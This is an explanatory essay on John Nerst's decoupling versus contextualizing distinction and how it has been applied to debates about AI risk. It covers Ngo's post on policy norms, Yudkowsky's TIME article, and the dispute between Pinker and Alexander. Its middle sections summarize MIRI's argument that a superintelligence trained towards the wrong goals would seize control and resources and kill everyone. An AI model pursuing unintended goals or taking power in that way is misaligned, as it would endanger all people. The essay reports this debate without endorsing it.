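# Decoupling and contextualizing: John Nerst's distinction in debates about AI risk

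## What is the difference between decoupling and contextualizing?

Decoupling means judging a claim apart from its associations, its speaker and its likely uses, while contextualizing means taking all of those into account. The Swedish blogger John Nerst drew the contrast in 2018 to make sense of a public quarrel about race and intelligence. Writers on AI risk later borrowed it to explain why people interpret the same warning so differently. The warning is usually about misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

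Nerst, a data scientist who writes the blog *Everything Studies*, coined the word "erisology" for his main interest, the study of disagreement. The word appears in the title of Rationally Speaking's 2019 podcast interview with him, *Erisology, the study of disagreement*. In a 2021 interview, Narratives' *Erisology with John Nerst*, he explained that philosophy, rhetoric, sociology and psychology each cover a part of disagreement, but there was no word for knowledge of the whole, as "biology" is the word for knowledge of life. Reverbcast's *The New Science of Arguing about Argument Theory* objected that rhetoric and argumentation theory have studied the subject for millennia. That is a fair complaint about the novelty of the field, but it doesn't count against the idea of decoupling.

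### The quarrel between Harris and Klein

In April 2017 the writer Sam Harris released a podcast conversation with Charles Murray, coauthor of *The Bell Curve*. The book reports differences in average IQ between racial groups and holds that genes probably play some part in them. Vox, the news site Ezra Klein had founded, published a critical reply by several academics. Harris and Klein argued by email, Klein wrote an article in March 2018, and Harris responded by publishing the emails. The two spoke in April 2018 on *Identity & Honesty*, an episode of Harris's podcast, Making Sense.

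Harris wanted the scientific claims judged as scientific claims. In notes he published with the emails, Harris (2018), *Ezra Klein*, complained that critics were destroying reputations "for the crime of honestly discussing scientific data". He added that people should be treated as individuals whatever the averages turned out to be, so he saw nothing in the data for decent people to fear. Klein thought no one could responsibly discuss the subject that way. In the central passage of his article, reprinted in DeLong (2018), *Sam Harris, Charles Murray, and the allure of race science*, Klein argued that, given American history, such discussions "need more care and context than they get" and ought to begin with the harm that claims of this kind have done.

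Nerst wrote a long essay on the exchange, "A Deep Dive into the Harris-Klein Controversy". According to Quillette's summary (2018), he thought the two men's real disagreement was over whether the topic belonged to science or to politics. Harris saw Murray as a scientist, while Klein saw him as a "policy entrepreneur". The Quillette article lends this some support, since it found that neither man would take a position on the genetic question they were supposedly fighting about.

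The emails match Nerst's contrast less closely. Klein disputed the science in them, arguing that the gap in scores can change and that the large rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century should make everyone less sure of Murray's conclusions. Harris said he had invited Murray to correct an injustice to an honest scholar, which is clearly a reason about context. So Nerst's contrast describes what each man demanded of the other better than it describes how either of them reasoned throughout.

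### Nerst's two kinds of people

The famous part of the essay is a section Nerst added at the end. Lucy Keer's *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) reproduces the core of it. Keer is a blogger whose earlier writing had given Nerst the idea.

Nerst's "high-decouplers" isolate ideas from one another and from their context. Scientists have to do this because their work involves holding some variables fixed while varying others and turning loose claims into narrow hypotheses. A high-decoupler believes that a speaker can isolate a claim just by saying "by X I don't mean Y". In this view, the speaker then has a right to have X assessed alone, and a listener who keeps returning to Y has changed the subject. If someone reports a difference between two groups and adds that it doesn't justify treating anyone worse, the high-decoupler considers the question of treatment settled and sees only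 the existence of the difference as open to discussion.

Nerst placed literary or artistic intellectuals at the other end, along with journalists, politicians and people in public relations. Their work depends on what words suggest as well as what they state. A novelist, for example, relies on associations that persist even when someone declares them irrelevant. To these people, whom Nerst calls "low-decouplers", the history and implications of an idea are part of the idea, and whoever puts it forward has to answer for them.

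Each type then misjudges the other. Chris Leong's *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* opens with a quotation from Nerst describing how this happens. Contextualizers see decouplers' ability to set aside a threatening implication as a lack of empathy for the people threatened, while decouplers see contextualizers' insistence that nobody can set it aside as plain bias and muddled thinking. This is the most useful part of Nerst's account, because it explains how two people can both leave a conversation convinced that the other argued in bad faith.

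### How the meaning changed from Stanovich to Leong

In the Narratives interview, Nerst traced the word "decoupling" from the psychologist Keith Stanovich to the blogger Sarah Constantin, then to Keer, and then to himself. Its meaning changed at each step.

Stanovich wanted to know why some people avoid reasoning errors that most others make. One of his examples, as Keer retells it, is a short argument: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things. The argument is invalid because the premises don't rule out nonliving things that also need water, but most university students judge it valid. Almost nobody makes this mistake when the same form has different content (all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects). Knowing that roses are living things makes it harder to check the logic. Cognitive decoupling is Stanovich's term for the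 ability to set such knowledge aside while reasoning.

In a 2013 paper with Maggie Toplak, Stanovich tied the ability to decouple to hypothetical thinking in general. A person who imagines how an action might turn out builds a temporary model of the world and has to keep it separate from beliefs about the real world. Stanovich and Toplak took this mechanism from a 1987 paper by Alan Leslie about children's pretending. A child who pretends a banana is a telephone makes a mental copy of "this is a banana", changes the copy, and leaves the original alone. Keer notes that if toddlers can already do this, the ability as described will hardly separate rational adults from irrational ones, and Stanovich would need a narrower definition.

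These puzzles also have known correct answers. The experimenter knows that facts about roses don't affect whether the argument is valid. In a public dispute, nobody has an answer key, and people are often arguing about which facts are relevant.

Keer's first post on the subject, *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018), quotes Constantin's summary of Stanovich, which describes decoupling as the ability to "block out context and experiential knowledge and just follow formal rules". Constantin speculated that there might be an "elite" of people who reason well about probabilities and also do well on tests of decoupling. She described decoupling as the opposite of holistic thinking and counted playing devil's advocate as an instance of it, which extends the idea somewhat from syllogisms towards conversation.

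Keer added an account of how decoupling feels. She has a mathematics degree and a physics doctorate and worked as a programmer, yet she finds step-by-step reasoning about bare symbols difficult and unpleasant. She recognized a stronger form of her own reaction in Sylvia Plath's novel *The Bell Jar*, whose narrator, Esther, loves botany for its leaf shapes and its words but is sickened by a physics course made of letters and numbers. Esther hates decoupling but still gets an A in physics, so being able to decouple must be separate from liking it. Keer also described the opposite of decoupling in positive terms, as a sensitivity to tone, unspoken cues and particular detail, whereas Stanovich's tests could register only a failure to screen something out.

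Nerst commented under that post on the day it appeared, 8 April 2018. He said he felt the reverse annoyance, at people whose thoughts seem to jump about by association, and asked for less hostility on both sides. A few days after reading Keer, he finished his essay on Harris and Klein, which applied the idea to public argument and widened it in two ways. First, as Keer later observed, Stanovich's mechanism separates one explicit belief from another, whereas Nerst meant separating a single idea from all the associations around it. Second, Nerst added that high-decouplers, who find it easy to isolate a claim, also think others owe it to them to do the same.

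The link between the two was a guess, and Nerst told Narratives that the section was "an afterthought". He had reasoned that people who enjoy formal abstraction might also be more inclined to think politics irrelevant to a scientific question. He had no data on this, and Stanovich's tests do not supply any, since a person may solve every puzzle about roses and still think that research on race needs a historical preface. The idea spread anyway, and the show notes for *John Nerst (Everything Studies) on Decoupling vs Contextualizing* (2020), an episode of Todd Nief's Show, credit it with explaining how smart people with good intentions can endlessly talk past each other. A year later Nerst felt that his much-quoted wording overstated the case a little, and he disliked seeing people use the term as a weapon. He said that the word now covered "a whole family of things", and that the political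 sense was one of the more peripheral ones. He thought the really important division was between the formal and exact on one side and the vague and sensory on the other.

The current pair of names appeared within weeks of Nerst's essay. Jacob Falkovich's *The context is conflict* (2018), a blog post from early May, summarized Nerst as describing two general ways that people think, "decoupling vs. contextualizing". Later that month, Leong kept these names in a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, partly to avoid the double negative in "low decoupling". Leong used them to classify the rules that people expect a conversation to follow, rather than to classify people as Nerst had.

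### Leong's two norms, and the murder example

Under decoupling norms, as defined in the revised wording of Leong's post, speakers have a right to expect others to consider a claim on its merits, without having to address worries about its broader context or implications. Under contextualizing norms, a responsible speaker has to weigh certain contextual factors and implications before deciding what to say. Each definition also includes a judgment of people who break the norms. Under decoupling norms, someone who keeps raising implications after a firm request to set them aside is probably reasoning carelessly or trying to deflect. Under contextualizing norms, someone who ignores the implications is probably unaware, uncaring or evasive. A person who follows one set of norms is therefore likely to be faulted under the other.

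Leong uses a deliberately silly statistic as an example. Suppose data showed that people born in even-numbered years commit murder at twice the rate of the general population. (In the original version, the group was blue-eyed people.) May a speaker simply say so, or should they add a disclaimer?

Decoupling norms allow a speaker to make the statement without a disclaimer, and allow listeners to raise objections that bear on whether it is true. A listener could ask how the researchers gathered the data, or point out that about half of all people are born in even-numbered years, so if their rate were really double the overall one, nobody born in an odd year would ever have killed anyone. But a listener may not object that the statement, though correct, should have come with a warning. Leong's imagined decoupler argues that adults in a free society should be able to state facts, that compulsory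 disclaimers are a mild form of censorship that could lead to a worse one, and that either kind hinders scientific progress.

Contextualizing norms start from the effects a statement will have on the people who hear it. Saying that people born in even years commit murder at twice the base rate may stigmatize all of them, though nearly all have killed nobody. If the base rate were 5 murders per 100,000 people a year (an invented figure), the doubled rate would be 10, and at least 99,990 of every 100,000 people born in even years would be innocent in that year. Leong's contextualizer asks the speaker to add a caveat like this, so that people of ill will cannot use the figure so easily, and insists that this requires no one to say anything untrue. Decouplers and contextualizers may agree on every number but disagree about whether a speaker who leaves out the caveat has done anything wrong.

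Leong treats the two norms as ends of a spectrum and doesn't side wholly with either. People can use true statements to wreck a group's reputation, and a member of the group who suspects such a plan would be naive to accept strict decoupling. But almost any remark can be dismissed as part of somebody's agenda. Leong advises judging case by case and preserving some places where people can consider claims in isolation. The definition does not specify which "certain" contextual factors a speaker must address, and critics later questioned that wording.

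### An ability, a disposition or a norm

"Decoupling" can mean an ability, a disposition or a norm. The ability is keeping background knowledge out of a piece of reasoning, which Stanovich's puzzles test. The disposition is what someone tends to do, and is comfortable doing, when nobody has asked for either approach. Keer wrote about this, and Nerst mostly did too. The norm is a rule about what speakers owe their listeners in a particular group or on a particular occasion. This is Leong's version, which Richard Ngo later applied to AI policy. Nerst's own passage mixes the three, since it describes scientists as people with "a knack for decoupling" who learn to take "this norm" for granted.

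The ability to decouple, the disposition to do so and a norm that calls for it can easily exist separately. Esther has the ability without the disposition. A philosopher may have both and still add the disclaimer when speaking to a newspaper, because the norm there is different.

Suppose someone hears an argument that a superintelligence could turn out misaligned, and replies that the companies issuing such warnings profit from the attention. The listener may be unable to follow the argument apart from its source, may follow it but find the speaker's motives more interesting, or may believe that anyone with money at stake should account for it before asking for a hearing. A clearer explanation would help in the first case but not in the third, where the speaker would have to talk about the money. We can't tell from the reply alone which case it is, so anyone who calls the listener a low-decoupler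 on that basis may be mistaking a rule of conversation for a cognitive defect.

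## How has the distinction been used in discussions of AI policy?

The main attempt to apply the distinction to AI is *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023), a short LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo used Leong's version of the distinction. He wanted to explain one reason sensible discussion of AI policy is difficult, and to warn people used to decoupling norms that outsiders will hear things they didn't mean.

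### Why a comparison sounds like a proposal

Ngo begins with two places where decoupling norms are strong, LessWrong itself and the field of axiology. Axiology is the philosophical study of which outcomes are better than others. If a philosopher says that, all else equal, a child's death in an accident is worse than the murder of an old person, colleagues may dispute this, but none will think the speaker wants to kill old people to save children from accidents. They take it for granted that morality includes other constraints, which the comparison does not address.

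In a setting with contextualizing norms, listeners may take the same sentence as partial support for the killing unless the speaker adds qualifications. Ngo's central claim is that policy discussions have contextualizing norms, so "Outcome X is worse than outcome Y" sounds like a recommendation to bring about Y in order to avoid X. He offers no survey or transcript to support this, but it is plausible because people in a policy discussion are there to decide what to do, and someone who ranks two outcomes is normally trying to influence the decision.

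Ngo's example of Y is a war. Suppose X is a catastrophe in which a misaligned superintelligence kills all eight billion people, and Y is a war that kills one billion. Almost anyone would agree that X is worse, but the comparison leaves out how likely the catastrophe is and whether a war would prevent it. Counting only people now alive, even a war certain to prevent the catastrophe would save lives on average only if the catastrophe had been more than 12.5% likely, because 12.5% of eight billion is one billion. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can agree that X is worse and still reject the war on arithmetic alone.

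Ngo's own reasons go further, since they could also restrain someone whose arithmetic favored the war. He lists five, leaving aside worries about reputation and allies. In the AI case they might look like this:

- The speaker may accept a moral rule against starting wars.
- Endorsing this war may make other wars more likely. If one government may bomb a data center to save humanity, other governments can use the same excuse on weaker grounds.
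- The speaker may have the power to start a war only because people trusted them not to. A defense minister who became convinced of the danger and attacked would be betraying that trust.
- Many people may disagree about the facts. Ngo says that starting the war alone could then mean defecting in an "epistemic prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. One government might be sure that AI will kill everyone, while another is just as sure that halting AI would be the disaster. If each uses force whenever it feels certain, both may end up with a result they like less than mutual restraint.
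- Many people may have different values, which Ngo calls a "moral prisoner's dilemma". For example, one side may care most about future generations and the other about people alive today.

A listener who hears only "X is worse than Y" can't tell whether the speaker accepts any of these reasons. Ngo therefore thinks the listener can often reasonably hear an endorsement, and he asks the speaker to do the extra work of being clear. The speaker could say, for example, "Extinction would be worse than a war, but I would still oppose starting a war to prevent it." Some people will decide that this longer version isn't worth the trouble and say nothing, which Ngo does not consider dishonest. He compares the extra work with the care people must take under decoupling norms before accusing someone of bad faith.

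One commenter agreed that speakers should avoid even accurate words if they expect the audience to misunderstand them. But the commenter also saw a case for talking the same way everywhere, because it makes a truthful person easier to understand.

### Why politics has these norms

Ngo thinks there are both bad and good reasons for contextualizing norms in politics. The bad reason is that people in politics avoid isolated statements because they are easy to criticize. The good reasons are that decoupling norms make some tricks easier. A speaker can build up a stereotype from literally true remarks about atypical members of a group, steer the conversation towards hypotheticals that put opponents on the defensive and then retreat to "just asking questions", or get an opponent to say something that the media will predictably misinterpret. A researcher who worries about AI faces the last two problems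 whenever an interviewer asks how many deaths would be acceptable to stop it. Under decoupling norms the researcher's honest answer might be a number, which would look terrible in a headline.

Ngo thinks that discussion of international policy is in some ways more decoupled than discussion of domestic policy or personal morality. People can openly advocate a violent intervention abroad if it has wide support, but advocating violence by individuals, or by a government against its own citizens, breaks a strong taboo. Ngo wants to keep that taboo, and he asks people not to confuse lawful force by legitimate authorities with unlawful, unilateral force. So people can discuss a treaty on AI training that governments would enforce with arms if necessary, but sabotage by an activist remains off limits.

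This is a useful line to draw, but it may have little to do with decoupling. When a politician argues for a naval blockade, the audience understands that the politician is recommending one, and merely finds it more acceptable than a call for violence at home.

Ngo's advice is about what listeners infer from a sentence, but some replies were about what they infer from who is saying it. One commenter said that humanities-minded acquaintances suspected tech people of believing their own hype, or of spreading alarm to make their products look powerful. A caveat about not wanting a war doesn't address that suspicion. Another commenter suggested that people who warn about AI should send a costly signal, like a startup founder who mortgages the family home to show investors that the business is serious. The reply was that a company would already be sending such a signal if it called its product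 deadly and asked for a halt, yet some people still saw the warnings as marketing. Someone then asked which companies had said this on the record, and the answer, in 2023, was "None explicitly".

### The sentence about nuclear risk

Ngo's post appeared on 1 April 2023, three days after TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for about twenty years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. The article soon came up at a White House press briefing, as a reader noted in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of it,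 *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

The replies to Ngo focused on one sentence in the article. Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should openly rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing an all-out nuclear war. In the same sentence he wanted them to declare that the nuclear powers in the alliance were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less of a danger. Some readers concluded that he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. On 31 March he answered that he had meant the risk of retaliation by the other side. If a country outside the agreement was building a data center that might kill everyone, he wrote, the allies should destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

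Ngo doesn't mention the article, but a commenter said that his post helped make sense of the hostile reactions to it on Twitter. The post only partly fits the case. The first half of Yudkowsky's sentence ranks two outcomes, as Ngo's examples do, but the second half recommends running a risk, so readers who read it as a policy proposal were right.

Another commenter on Ngo's post thought Ngo had mistaken a limit of memory for a norm. In this view, most people can't reliably keep two statements and the relation between them in mind, so they turn "X would imply Y" into "X, and also Y". Readers who already know how deterrence works can fit Yudkowsky's sentence into what they know. Others have to hold all of it in mind at once, and when they fail, they replace it with a simpler and crazier sentence. The commenter conceded that a short lesson on international relations would have improved the article,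 but argued that making a habit of such simplification would be catastrophic, because nobody can work out how to make AI safe without discussing complicated things.

One commenter doubted this diagnosis. They suspected that people can follow an implication when they care about the subject, but refuse to reason from a premise they believe is false. A person who is sure that AI can't cause extinction sees no point in asking what would be justified if it could.

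Neither commenter had evidence about actual readers, though researchers could easily collect some. They could show people a sentence with the same structure but a less alarming subject, such as a town that accepts some risk of flooding to reduce the risk of fire. If memory is the problem, readers should garble that sentence too. If they garble only the sentence about AI, the subject must be part of the cause.

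A simpler explanation is that Yudkowsky worded the sentence badly. One commenter replied that "run some risk" is vague, and claimed that most smart people, given five minutes to look for the passages where a misreading would do the most damage, would have picked the ones about nuclear exchanges. Another advised solving problems in places that allow more precise discussion and using much simpler forms for the public. Yudkowsky thought that any plain reading made his meaning clear. But his correction counts against him, since it mainly added who would use nuclear weapons first, which the original sentence had left out. A few more words would have ruled out the worst misreading without his having to explain deterrence.

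A more damaging reply to this use of the distinction is that the charitable reading also depends on context. Those who blame contextualizing for the misreading treat the charitable reading, about deterrence and red lines, as the decoupled one, but the sentence mentions neither. Readers who supply them are using a different context from the one that suggests a call for nuclear war. A strictly decoupled reader would take "some risk" to mean only a risk of unstated size. One of Yudkowsky's defenders unintentionally supported this point by saying that Yudkowsky's meaning should be clear either to a pedantic decoupler or to someone who knew his earlier writing on deterrence. If context can lead to the right reading as well as the wrong one, calling the people who misread him contextualizers doesn't explain their mistake.

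Some readers also objected to the policy itself. One commenter suspected that the hostile reactions had less to do with norms than with how far people would go to slow down AI, since anyone who doesn't think doom is certain will balk at Yudkowsky's measures. The same commenter evidently also misread the proposal, describing Yudkowsky as accepting global nuclear war if it slowed AI down. Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had neither said this nor believed it.

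The argument then turned to a tweet in which Yudkowsky answered a question about how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He said that enough people should survive to form "a viable reproductive population", with a sustainable food supply, because there would still be a chance of reaching the stars someday. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

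A critic in the thread saw no evidence that he wanted a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. Someone replied that a war with survivors is preferable to the death of all life on Earth, and that this was exactly the kind of comparison Ngo had described. The critic agreed with the comparison if AGI was certain to kill everyone, but said that nobody had justified that certainty. Another commenter answered that the choice is between two risks, so nobody needs to be certain about either.

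By this point the people arguing had separated the comparison from the policy, and they still disagreed about how dangerous AGI is and what that danger would justify. Contextualizing norms might help explain why some people thought Yudkowsky wanted a first strike, although the loose wording explains it at least as well. Those norms can't explain opposition from people who had read him correctly. The whole exchange took place on LessWrong, which Ngo had described as having very strong decoupling norms.

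### How far the usage has spread

Ngo's post was popular on LessWrong, but there is little record of other people there applying the distinction to AI. The site's *Decoupling vs Contextualizing* page lists 13 posts, the latest from January 2026. Ngo's has 235 points from readers' votes, compared with 185 for Leong's. Roman Leventov's "Worrisome misunderstanding of the core issues with AI transition", from January 2024, is the only other post whose title plainly concerns the dangers or governance of AI, and it has 5 points. Two posts by Timofey Ishimtsev from January 2026, with one point each, have "Inverse Turing Test" in their titles, but one is about rationalist communities and the other is about recognizing consciousness.

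A post's place on the list is weak evidence that its author was using the distinction, because other people can add the label. According to the Alignment Forum's *Decoupling vs Contextualizing*, a page on LessWrong's sister site, Leventov labeled his own post, but Steve Byrnes labeled Ngo's. Oliver Sourbut added the label to Yudkowsky's "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization". Yudkowsky published that essay on 7 April 2018, before Nerst had finished his essay on Harris and Klein, so Yudkowsky can't have been applying Nerst's version of the idea.

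The pages that LessWrong lists as linking to Ngo's post show a similar pattern. All date from 2023, and most are from the first weeks after he published it. They include a digest of popular forum posts, an issue of an AI newsletter, and a post about whether deploying AGI would be an act of aggression. The list can't show how many people used the idea elsewhere or without linking to the post.

Ngo quotes Leong's definitions in their older wording and doesn't mention Nerst. Ngo, not Nerst, makes the claim that policy audiences hear comparisons as endorsements. The original version of Leong's post, *Decoupling vs Contextualising Norms*, links to Nerst's essay and notes that Nerst had passed up the chance to post about the topic on LessWrong. This helps explain why readers there know the idea mostly in Leong's form.

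## Does it explain who is persuaded by arguments about misaligned superintelligence?

Nerst's distinction suggests that decouplers would be more likely than contextualizers to accept the argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Each step of that argument assumes the earlier ones. Decouplers would be willing to judge each step on its merits and to accept a strange conclusion if every step looked sound. Contextualizers would first want to know who is making the argument and what purpose it serves, and many would dislike the answers. This prediction goes beyond Nerst's essay, which was about a quarrel over race and IQ. The distinction describes some of the objections fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of who ends up worried.

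### The argument in five steps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a full version of the argument in 2025. MIRI's *The Problem* has five steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. Computers have usually overtaken people soon after they could do a task at all. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days.
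2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals. It needs no feelings for this. It only has to keep steering the world towards some result, as the chess program Stockfish keeps looking for a way to win whatever its opponent does. MIRI thinks that completing long projects in a surprising world is essentially the same thing.
3. The goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust the system until it behaves well in training, and other goals may produce the same behavior. Natural selection favored ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave people a taste for sugar, which now leads them to junk food.
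4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Control and resources help with almost any goal, people compete for both, and the more capable side would win.
5. Governments can still prevent this by halting progress towards superintelligence everywhere.

A decoupler who reached the third step would ask whether it is true. They might question whether training really leaves an AI's goals so loosely determined, and whether natural selection is a fair comparison when developers can test a system and retrain it. MIRI answers that a system too weak to take over is in a different situation from one that could, so good behavior from the weaker system reveals little about how the stronger one would behave. A contextualizer would ask who claims that nobody can control these systems, whether their income or standing depends on the problem, and who would gain from the worldwide ban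 proposed at the end of the argument.

But the third step is partly about people and their motives. MIRI argues that AI companies aren't taking the problem seriously, noting that OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. MIRI also names eminent scientists who share its fears, so it evidently doesn't expect readers to ignore who is speaking.

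Judging the steps one at a time also doesn't have to lead to MIRI's conclusion. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. To get 90% from the first four steps, a reader would have to give each of them about 97%, assuming that the earlier ones hold. A reader who gives each step 80% gets 41%, and one who gives each 50% gets about 6%. All three have decoupled equally well. Some optimists about AI get their low estimates by splitting the argument into stages and multiplying. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", partly because people forget that a later step becomes more likely once the earlier ones have come true. He and these optimists disagree about probability, but they are all judging the argument on its merits.

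Disputes of this kind are common. In the LessWrong comments on *The Problem*, readers challenged the claim that AI vastly outstrips people almost as soon as it can do a task. Someone asked whether the main point would still hold if people usually stopped being competitive within a few years instead. The reply was that this would make the argument for an AI takeover substantially more complicated. The difference matters because a few years of roughly human-level AI would give people time to study such systems before they faced a superior one.

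Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have also engaged with its premises without accepting the whole case. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but objects that the book leaves other assumptions unstated and undefended. Kraus (2025) makes a similar objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

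### Objections to the argument and to the people behind it

AlgorithmWatch is a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, criticizes "longtermist abstractions". They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and they connect it with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good.

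Several of their objections concern the content of the argument. They say that people treat AGI as certain to arrive, which turns a political choice into a fixed condition that all other policy has to fit. They also object to false precision. The share of coin flips that land heads is a frequency, but an expert's guess about an unprecedented event is not. Longtermists nevertheless multiply such guesses by virtually endless future generations, and no present concern can outweigh the result. Dignity and justice are hard to put into such a calculation, so they count for less. Müller and Spielkamp also describe another route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy, cooperation fails, and society can no longer deal with any existential threat. They think this route is about as plausible as misalignment and gets far less attention.

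A decoupler could assess all of this without knowing anything about the people involved. Some of it misses MIRI's argument, which doesn't depend on endless future generations. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive now amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The charge that MIRI treats AGI as inevitable also fits poorly, because the fifth step of its argument is that governments can stop it. Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky's TIME article as an example of pessimistic determinism, although he wrote it to demand a shutdown. Their point about guesses is stronger, since MIRI's 90% figure is a judgment that no one can check against a record of past superintelligences.

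Their other objections concern who backs the argument and who benefits from it. They report that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Its fellowship program also placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. They add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, which keep profiting as long as AI stays under control and would have no use for profits if it didn't. Focusing on extinction also lets the companies look responsible without answering for harms they are causing now.

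None of this shows whether the third step is true, but Müller and Spielkamp want to change what governments and funders focus on more than they want to refute that step. They say they take long-term risks seriously. They don't use Nerst's terms, and it would be hard to call them low-decouplers when so much of their paper is about probability and moral theory.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic and caused public alarm with a Twitter thread about the dangers of AI. *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, a response from the political news site Talking Points Memo, is closer to what the hypothesis describes. The writer admits to lacking the background to settle questions about AI, and looks instead for knowledgeable people who argue in good faith. It gave the writer "a lot of pause" that many of the people giving the warnings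 belong to overlapping communities of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, where ideas the writer considers absurd are popular.

That is a sensible reason for looking at the speakers, because someone who can't check the premises has to rely on somebody. But the writer also says that the absurdity of these communities doesn't show that AI is fine. The writer openly contextualizes but remains undecided, whereas the hypothesis predicts rejection. Ball's article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, fits the hypothesis better. Its introduction says that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

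Context can also make the warnings more credible. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asks about the critics' motives and argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to suspicion of the people giving the warnings with facts about them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

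The last case is the kind of costly signal that one of Ngo's commenters asked for in 2023. A reader who judges arguments by their sources could reasonably become more worried after learning about it. Alexander's facts answer the suspicion that the warnings are marketing well, but they don't address Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about neglected harms, which would apply even if everyone giving the warnings were sincere.

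### Pinker against Alexander

In autumn 2026 Alexander argued publicly with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, while Pinker finds most such scenarios preposterous. If the hypothesis were right, they should have been on the same side, since Alexander is a leading rationalist writer and Pinker, who wrote a book called *Rationality*, described the two of them as fellow rationalists.

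Pinker had objected to the form of the argument years earlier. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted him in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he complained of a "chain of abstract reasoning" that adds one dubious assumption after another. He thought the discussion had lost touch with evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI. Someone can make this objection after examining every step closely, because small errors build up in a long chain of reasoning that isn't checked against anything outside it. In the same passage, though, Pinker said that the people worried about AI overlapped with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities and shared bad habits with them.

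On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined. His reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), apologized for any offense and said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. Pinker, the skeptic, was asking for something very close to what Nerst's high-decoupler demands. Alexander, who believes in the danger, objected to insinuations, accusing Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

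In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) then took up Pinker's arguments in order. In the first, as Alexander quotes it, Pinker disputes MIRI's first step by denying that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

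Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and the expectation that later models will surpass people in the same sense. He added that different mental abilities tend to rise together in humans and other animals, and that AI models that translate better also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. He also brought up their 2022 discussion of early models' failure to work out that two trophies plus one make three. Pinker had guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did.

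The failed prediction is evidence against Pinker's theory, and Alexander also used it to call him stubborn. But it doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, because an AI could beat people on every written test and still have to wait for laboratory results. MIRI accepts that such waiting would slow a superintelligence down, but expects it to find ways to need fewer experiments. So there is a real question about how much thinking can replace experiments, and it has nothing to do with how either man feels about context.

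Both men also brought character into the dispute. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would impugn Pinker's honor after dealing with the arguments. Pinker's longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), begins with a scenario that Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points in the novelist's voice, lists other disagreements. In it, Pinker thinks we are protected because AI depends on chips and electricity made by people, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. They agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and disagree only about the nature of the machine. Satire is weak evidence of anyone's views, but this account matches what the two men dispute in their letters. Pinker's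 later podcast interview, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), was also about premises, such as whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

These two people show that someone can argue premise by premise, insist on separating ideas from people, and still reject the conclusion, though two cases can't disprove a general tendency.

### Forecasts, co-authors and public opinion

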